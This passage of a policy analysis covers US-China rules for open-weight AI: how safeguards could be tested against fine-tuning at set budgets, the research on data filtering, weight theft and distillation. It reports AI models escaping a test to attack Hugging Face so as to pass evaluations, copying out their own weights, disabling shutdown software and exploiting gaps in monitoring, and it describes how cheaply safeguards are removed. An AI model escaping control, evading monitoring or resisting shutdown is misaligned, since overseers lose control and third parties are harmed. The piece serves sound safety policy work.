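Ion Stoica's objection that capable models will spread anyway is much stronger against a rule in one country than against a joint one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone halted all frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China halted too, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a halt rather than a limit on releasing weights, but they suggest that a bilateral limit could delay the spread of capable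 models considerably longer than a unilateral one.

Hall reports that Stoica also questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI, which is a harder objection to answer. If governments restricted only open release, closed developers could keep selling abilities that nobody else was allowed to publish. In July, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

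Other countries would have their own reasons to object. MacCarthy doubts that they would give up Chinese models after seeing the US government suddenly cut off access to American ones, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. An agreement between the United States and China would also leave other countries dependent on whatever the two chose to permit.

Scher and colleagues reply to a similar objection that the current race is worse, because it could end with between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That may be a fair defence of their own treaty, which would also stop closed laboratories, but it does not justify a rule that restrains only open developers. The red lines that Loke and Casper suggest for both open and closed models would be fairer. A narrow rule, such as a ban on publishing models that help to design pathogens, would also be fairer,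 because very few people would lose anything useful.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Opponents of restrictions can cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at the time that the intruder was a group of escaped OpenAI models looking for information that would help them pass their evaluations.

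Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried frontier models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

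Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed to defend itself. Sherman accepts that such models could contain backdoors and undercut American competitors, but wants policymakers to judge them by use and context rather than by country. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

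The case is good evidence against a general ban on Chinese models, but weaker evidence against limits on release. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model that they can run themselves. A limit on future releases would not have affected GLM-5.2, which was already public. A rule delaying every release by six months would have kept it unavailable, because the model was only about a month old.

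Developers of closed models could also give trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already does this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which MacCarthy and Schonander say has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. But the developer decides who gets access, and no Chinese institution was included at the start. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than researchers who work on defence. Users of such a service might also have to send confidential evidence to another company during an emergency.

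Stronger safeguards on open models could create the same problem Hugging Face had with closed ones. If GLM-5.2 had refused to analyse attack commands and its refusals had been very hard to remove, it would have been no use to the investigators either. A company that hosts a closed model can check a customer's identity and lift a restriction, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. A standard for open models would therefore have to block serious attacks without blocking the people who investigate them, even though attackers and investigators often send a model the same commands.

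## What a shared safeguard standard could require and test

Loke and Casper's shared standard and MacCarthy's proposed certificate both need a test that no government has yet published. The test would have to measure how a model behaves at release and what it can do after other people have modified it. Researchers know roughly how to design such a test. The harder problem is that most of the safeguards they have publicly tested can be defeated for an amount of money a student could afford.

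### Passing at a budget

A model passes at budget B if no modification within that budget gives it a score above a limit T on a dangerous task. A modification could be fine-tuning (further training on new text), a direct edit to the weights, or a connection to outside information. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification that uses none of the budget, so the model as released must also score no higher than T.

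In symbols, let c(m) be the cost of a modification m, and let S(m) be the model's score on the task after that modification. The worst case at budget B is

W(B) = the highest S(m) among all modifications with c(m) ≤ B

and the model passes if W(B) ≤ T. A bigger budget includes every cheaper modification, so W(B) can only rise or stay level as B grows. A model that passes at $10,000 therefore also passes at $1,000, but the reverse does not hold.

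Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is a simulated attack on a computer network, scored from 0 to 100, and that T is 50. Testers look for the most damaging modification at each price:

| Budget B | Highest score testers find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15 | Pass |
| $100 | 28 | Pass |
| $1,000 | 42 | Pass |
| $10,000 | 67 | Fail |

The model passes at $1,000 and fails at $10,000, but the failure is much more certain than the pass. The testers have proof of the failure, an altered model that scores 67. The pass means only that they found no way to exceed 50 for $1,000 or less. Testers can't try every possible modification, so their best result is a lower bound on W(B). If another team later reached 61 for $800, that would show that the model should have failed at $1,000, but people would already have downloaded it. Governments could allow for this by requiring a pass at, for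 example, ten times the budget they worry about.

Developers of protective training methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. But when outside teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to a review that *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason for common tests. A standard should therefore require someone other than the developer to look for the worst case.

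### Which attackers a budget covers

A standard that assumes an attacker budget of $100 would cover a curious hobbyist. At $10,000 it would also cover a small criminal group, and at $1 million a well-funded one. No budget would cover a state with its own AI laboratory, since the state could train a dangerous model itself. The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch effectively caps the budget B, because nobody would pay more than that to alter an existing model.

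These labels are too generous, however, because only one person has to pay. Someone who spends $10,000 removing a model's safeguards can upload the result, and every hobbyist can then use it for free. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. B should therefore reflect what the richest person willing to share the modified model would spend, which is probably far more than a typical attacker has.

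Attacks may also get cheaper over time. If the cost of an attack halved every year, a $10,000 attack would cost $1,000 after a little over three years, and the weights would still be in circulation. Money is also an imperfect measure, since an attacker may lack the skill or the right data. A standard would have to specify whether B includes skill and data or only the cost of renting computer chips.

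The limit T depends on what people can already do. If a public model already scores 60, limiting the next one to 50 protects hardly anyone. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones by some months on cyber skills, so governments could watch what happens once a closed model reaches a given score and set T before an open model gets there.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data as possibly related to biological threats, and the filtered models were trained on none of these. For one version, a small classifier then checked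 the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. That pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice quiz on harmless biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on this quiz, against 25% for random guessing, so a government that set T on it would have measured test-taking tricks as well as biology. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. In a harder format that did not let the models compare options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

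O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

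The result is much less impressive in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, which costs $50. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to use it. Filtering of this kind would probably fail a standard that set B at even $100.

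Filtered models can still use harmful information that is supplied to them, a weakness that fine-tuning does not reveal. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers add that someone who can find the right passage might not need the model, so the extra danger may be limited. Teaching the models false information about biological threats did not help, and often left them scoring higher on the questions.

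Casper and colleagues conclude from the published studies that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing requests. One attempt at filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This uncertainty complicates a shared standard because governments' public tests of open models have concentrated on cyber attacks.

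### Results from 2026

Studies published this year have made filtering harder to undo, though so far only on small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) tested removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning.

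In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi did more than filter medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest of their four models, with 1.03 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This ratio grew from about 3 in the smallest model to about 20 in the largest, and the damage to other subjects was limited.

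The method multiplies a very small cost, though. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the attack on the largest model took

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

At the prices and chip speeds that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is less than a minute on one chip, or about four cents. Nobody has published a test of the main question, whether the advantage keeps growing in models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

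Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard is to remove viral proteins from the training data. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

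Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79. Training the same model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at those prices, so an attacker who starts from the published weights avoids nearly all of that cost. The researchers think cheaper attacks may exist, and their figures leave out the cost of finding the data, most of which is public in this field. They measured the models' skill with viral proteins but did not estimate the resulting risk of harm. They suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well, and an agreement between states could include such controls.

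Recovery took more effort in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. But the results conflict when that effort is measured relative to the original training: their larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less. The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. For now, results from small models would not be enough to approve a large one, so testers would have to attack the large model itself.

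### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can train a model to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone alters it, instead of keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest public test of this approach. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, with nine types of modification. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some altered models agreed to everything but were too damaged to be much use to a criminal.

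Each harmful answer received a score from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. If a standard set the limit T at 0.7 on this scale, all 21 models would fail.

A standard for powerful open models can't rely on refusals, at least with present methods. It would do better to test what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. Refusals still stop people who don't bother to remove them, but a government should not treat them as a reason to allow the release of a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only make this take more work.

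### Delaying a release or withholding a version

A developer can also delay publishing the weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first let security partners it had vetted try the model, then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. One observer told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to the observer's knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release.

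Delaying a model's release gives testers time to find a failure while the developer can still act, and gives defenders time to repair their own systems. It does not change W(B), because an attacker who waits two weeks can then do everything they could have done on the first day. The most useful timing rule in a shared standard might be that the delay period begins only when outside testers can fine-tune the model, not just send it questions.

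A developer could also publish a weaker version and keep the strongest one on its own servers. Z.ai said it would offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen report. It is unclear whether or how the company separated those functions from the weights that anyone can download. Researchers are developing a training method that would allow such a separation. It collects a model's dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can delete before publication, Maiwald and colleagues explain. Trusted users would get the full model through a service, and everyone else would get the reduced one. The public version would still have to pass the test, because someone might train the deleted knowledge back into it.

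If no current method can keep a dangerous skill out of a model at a reasonable B, withholding the weights is the only option on this list that would reliably pass. It is also the option that most directly affects companies whose business is publishing weights.

### How governments test open models now

CAISI appears to have published more assessments of Chinese open models than any other government body. It tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and, that November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at its release. The following spring, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed between July and the autumn.

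The government has since renamed the centre to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent agency, NIST, describes its duties on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include evaluating "adversary" systems and searching them for hidden backdoors. The centre is also charged with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, which may make other countries wonder how neutral its results are.

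CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers the agency rented. They first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up properly. Then they sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both as written and reworded with the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks in building tools to exploit software flaws that staff gave it without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

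CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using only prompts, which in terms of the standard is a budget close to zero. It did not test any version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound. Its measurements of hacking ability are more informative. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the practical tasks, so a version without refusals would probably score about the same on them, unless someone also trained it to be better at hacking.

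Testers have been able to run fewer tests before a model is published. When the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) examined Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests. One used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but the institutes never saw it take full control of the target, which the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3 also completed the institutes' simulated attack on a corporate network once, but the network had no defenders, so this does not show that it could break into a well-run company.

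Chinese organisations test open models too, though their published work is harder to compare. The think-tank tests of coding models that Loke and Casper cite in The Wire China overlap with CAISI's work on hacking. In October, a Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model over long tasks. The model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes no test of whether the model resists shutdown. Drafters of a joint standard would have to decide whether it should cover such behaviour or only what people can make a model do.

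### The international testing network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body best placed to agree on methods. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the network took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

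Members have run several joint exercises. One, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which matters for open models because people use them in so many languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant. It does not list China. In July 2025, the network published another exercise on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

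The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide covers tests that a computer can grade. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, check that the test really measures it, and use the same scoring rules for every model. They may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find the most each can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability. They should also record every change they make.

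All of this would help measure S, the score in the standard. But the guide expressly leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so it can't help governments choose T. The members have not yet agreed on how to test a model after someone has tampered with it.

More guidance is coming on two topics, but neither is specifically about altered models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members will turn to agents next. The American centre has published a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

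### Where governments could accept each other's results

Mutual recognition means one government accepts another's test result without repeating the test. Countries do this with medicines and aircraft parts. For open-weight models, the prospects are better for some parts of the standard than for others.

| Part of the standard | How close the methods are |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability of the released model | Close between the UK and US; no published comparison with Chinese tests |
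| Scoring rules and record-keeping | Agreed in general terms by the network's ten members |
| Dangerous biology and chemistry | Far apart, partly because institutes keep their questions secret |
| Ability after modification | No common method |
| Loss of human control | Tests in several countries, but no shared standard |
| The values of B and T | No agreed figures |

Hacking ability is the best candidate for a shared threshold. On short tasks, the British institute found GLM-5.2's cyber skills about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, and its American counterpart, CAISI, reached the same result with partly different tests. But CAISI's report of early July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the Chrome test, while the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24% and did not explain the difference. If the threshold T had been 23%, the model would have been below it in one report and above it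 in the other. Governments would need to fix the test settings in advance, including how long a model may work on each task, or treat scores near the threshold as undecided.

A shared standard is harder to test in biology because CAISI's questions are private, and its test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct. Another government would have to accept the result on trust. There is good reason to keep the questions private, since published ones could leak into training data or help an attacker. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators explain their aims and methods fully but withhold dangerous material and details of successful attacks. The same approach could work for tests of altered models. A government could publish the score it reached at each budget and show the method only to a few partners.

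Tampering tests are the largest gap, and the common framework that the Paris signatories promised has not yet filled it. Testing could also be expensive. Hossain and colleagues' study used nine types of attack with 40 settings each, which comes to 360 runs per model. If each run cost the full $10,000 of a strict budget, testing one model would cost $3.6 million, while an attacker would have to pay only for the run that worked. Testers can save money by starting with the cheapest attacks and stopping as soon as one pushes the score above T, because one successful attack is enough to fail the model. A model that passes would still need every run, so it would cost the most to test.

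Politics makes the United States and China less likely to recognise each other's certificates than they would be if only testing methods mattered. CAISI says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI (2026)), which includes no Chinese evaluators. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. American officials who took that view would be unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate, and Chinese officials could have the same doubt about American ones.

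The two governments need to recognize each other's test results mainly before a release, when foreign testers cannot yet download the model. The alternative is to give those testers direct access, but China is unlikely to give CAISI the unpublished weights of a new Kimi model, and the United States is just as unlikely to give a Chinese laboratory Amazon's next model. A more realistic first step would be for both countries to test the same public model at the same budgets and compare the scores. GLM-5.2 would be a good choice because British and American results are already available, and the model is old enough that neither side would lose much by being frank about it.

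## Agreements on stolen and copied models

Rules on releasing models apply only to developers who choose to publish them. A closed model's weights can also become public through theft, and a company can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. No international agreement explicitly addresses either problem. The closest is a 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents against commercial cyber-theft. A declaration signed by ten governments in November 2026 covers the theft of AI technology in general terms, but it is not legally binding, and China is not a party.

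### How a closed model gets out

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of model weights out of a developer's control. Outsiders can break in and copy the weights, or an employee or customer with legitimate access can copy them. In both cases, the thief gets the whole model.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but the model kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running it on laptops. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, which appeared on Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and did not insist on its removal.

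Neither model was especially dangerous, but both leaks made restricted models open without anyone deciding to release them or testing whether open release was safe. A frontier model leak would matter much more, because the stolen file would lack the host's safeguards and would give the thief the best current capabilities months before open models normally reach them.

A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would give away its advantage. Criminals might sell them, and an angry employee might post them online. A secret copy is still a risk, because whoever holds it may guard it less carefully than the developer did.

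In distillation, a company sends a closed model many questions through the ordinary service, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. No file leaves the developer's servers, and the new model has different weights and is usually weaker than the original. But the company chooses which answers to use and can leave out the refusals. If it then publishes its model, some of the closed model's abilities become freely available without the safeguards.

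A model running as an agent with access to its own weights could also copy itself out. In tests that the evaluation group Apollo Research published in 2024, two models tried to copy files labelled as their own weights to another server. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of a test and into another company's systems, but a model can reach other computers without moving its weights there. Better security and early warning would help against self-copying, but a pledge against theft would not, because there is no thief to restrain.

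### What an agreement could contain

| Provision | Closest existing text | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No state-backed theft | US-China pledge and G20 statement, both 2015 | Covers theft for commercial advantage only |
| Minimum security for weights | EU AI Act and its code of practice; Seoul commitments | No agreed international level |
| Prompt notice of a loss | EU code of practice; California's frontier AI law | No duty to warn other countries |
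| Refusal to host or use stolen weights | None specific to weights; ordinary trade-secret law | No common duty on platforms or cloud companies |
| Help with investigation | US-China pledge; cybercrime conventions | No special procedure for weights |

The EU's code of practice has the most precise rule on reporting. Developers that follow it report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, which could happen months after the weights appear online. The US and China could use their incident channel to warn each other, but neither government has defined what it must report.

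Companies have reasons to keep a theft quiet, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and the hope that the thief will also keep it quiet. An agreement would therefore have to let a developer report a theft confidentially at first. If the weights then appeared online, governments would need to warn hospitals, banks and power companies at once, because attackers could start using the model the same day.

No existing agreement obliges platforms or cloud companies to refuse stolen weights, although refusal may be the most useful measure once a thief has posted them. Few people can run the largest models without a cloud company, so if the main ones refused, most people could not use a stolen frontier model. The developer could help hosts recognize the file by giving them a digital fingerprint of it instead of the file. Hosts would have to compare altered copies more closely. Like every other control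 on hosting, this would not work for small models.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 already commits its parties to help one another investigate computer crime. The United States is a party, but China is not. China signed a newer UN convention on cybercrime at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign it there. The UN convention takes effect only after forty states have ratified it.

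Paul Triolo's list of possible red lines between Washington and Beijing includes model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for" in the next phase of the talks. They may be right, but the two governments have agreed on theft before, when they hardly trusted each other on the subject.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber-theft

On 25 September 2015, after weeks of reports that the United States was preparing sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would steal intellectual property by hacking or "knowingly support" others who did. The pledge included trade secrets and other confidential business information, and applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two sides also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber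 activity, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for stalled requests. In November the G20 leaders adopted a very similar sentence on theft, so the principle has the political support of most large economies.

Closed weights are a trade secret, so the pledge already covers their theft by a Chinese or American agency for a company at home. It doesn't cover theft for an army or an intelligence service, which both governments wanted to remain free to commit against each other. This exception is very wide for weights, because the same file is useful to a company and to an army. The wording is also hard to apply to a state that steals a model and publishes it, since everyone, including foreign companies, would gain the advantage.

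In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 network break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of links to China. The monthly number had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited China's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the fall may reflect hackers becoming more careful.

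Accusations of breach started almost immediately. In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the US and British governments said the campaign broke China's commitments. China denied it. The pledge had no procedure for settling such a dispute, and neither the US nor China had to accept the other's evidence.

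The record suggests that a pledge backed by a credible threat can reduce theft for a few years. For weights, a reduction may not be enough. Suppose hackers make 60 attempts a year on frontier weights and each has a 5% chance of success (both numbers are invented). The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If a pledge cut the attempts by 90%, to six, the chance would fall to

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

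That is a large improvement, but it still leaves a one-in-four chance each year of losing a file that nobody can recall. Reducing the number of thefts protects an AI developer less than it protects a car maker, because a single theft can take everything that matters about a model.

### NSTM-4 and the evidence of distillation

Distillation has concerned American officials for much of 2026. On 23 April the White House's science office sent the heads of federal departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*. Michael Kratsios, who wrote it, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models, Newsday reported. He said the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted by Asia Times, and jailbreaks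 to expose proprietary information.

Kratsios conceded that the copies do not fully match the originals' performance. He also wrote that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which quotes that passage, describes the culprits as cracking into American networks. This confuses distillation with a break-in, since distillers mostly use accounts on a service open to customers, even if they lie about who they are.

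The memorandum is an internal US government instruction and contains no request to China. The Next Web reported that it commits officials to share intelligence about foreign distillation with American developers and to explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of foreign distillation campaigns, create a public list of those behind them and authorise sanctions (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

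NSTM-4 names no companies, but American developers had done so in February. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its Claude models 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so the pattern is visible only when someone connects the accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for some 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and better-hidden methods.

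This is serious evidence, but nearly all of it comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. During the Beijing summit in May, Anthropic published a paper warning that Chinese laboratories could use distillation and gaps in chip controls to come within months of the best American models.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations as an attempt to hold back its companies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) similarly treats NSTM-4 as part of domestic American pressure for tighter technology controls, alongside a bill on chipmaking equipment. It views Scott Bessent's talk of keeping models from non-state actors more favorably, because that shifts attention from the two states' rivalry to a threat they share.

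A provision on theft could take the same approach. Both countries have reason to keep criminals away from unpublished weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, but a thief could have defeated the purpose of the delay by stealing the weights on the first day. China is much less likely to accept a provision on distillation, because it would restrain China's leading companies and mainly protect American ones.

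### Why distillation is harder to define and prove

Anyone who copies secret weights without permission has plainly taken something, whereas a distiller collects answers that the developer sells to the public. Developers commonly let customers own the answers but forbid using them to train a competing model, so the distiller's offence is mainly a breach of contract. Training on a model's outputs is also routine. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and so much AI-written text is now online that anyone who trains on web pages will unintentionally absorb some of a rival's answers.

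A ban could concentrate on deception through false identities, networks of proxy accounts and jailbreaks. NSTM-4 describes the campaigns in roughly those terms, and the distinction is workable. Such a ban would not cover a company that paid for access under its own name and trained on the answers anyway, or one that bought the answers from a data broker without asking where they came from.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is harder to prove than theft. Investigators can establish theft by comparing the two models' weights, because long runs of matching numbers would rule out coincidence. A distilled model has its own weights, and often a different size and design. It may repeat the original model's phrases or even introduce itself as Claude, but a model can pick up both habits from ordinary web text. The original developer's records may identify an intermediary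 rather than the final customer. Even if they identify the customer, only the customer's own records could confirm that the answers were used for training.

The amount of copied text is also a poor measure of how much the copying helped. If the answers in Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. But a small number of excellent examples can make a large difference late in training, so the accuser and the accused can agree on the amount copied and still dispute whether it was decisive or trivial.

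The 2015 pledge applies to governments, but NSTM-4 accuses "foreign entities". To call distillation a breach of the pledge, Washington would have to show that the Chinese state conducted or knowingly supported it, and that model outputs sold to the public count as confidential information.

Negotiators could leave most of this out of an agreement on open-weight safety, because a test before release would measure what a model can do after modification, whether its developer trained it on a rival model's answers or relied on its own research. Courts and trade officials could handle the commercial dispute. Stolen weights need a separate provision because a thief will not submit them for testing.

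### The November 2026 accord on AI supply chains

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The US State Department, which published the official text, lists the signatories as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The press described the declaration as an accord to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported nine signatories, following the Financial Times, whose list left out Singapore.

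*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the declaration's definition of sensitive technologies, which includes software, knowledge, materials and manufacturing capabilities. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring significant military or intelligence advantages, create undue economic leverage or endanger security. The State Department's account of what the declaration protects does not mention model weights. Closed frontier weights easily fit the definition, but published weights hardly do, since anyone can already download them.

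The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies members should work on together. It also supports cooperation in enforcing national policies that protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". It does not mention weights either.

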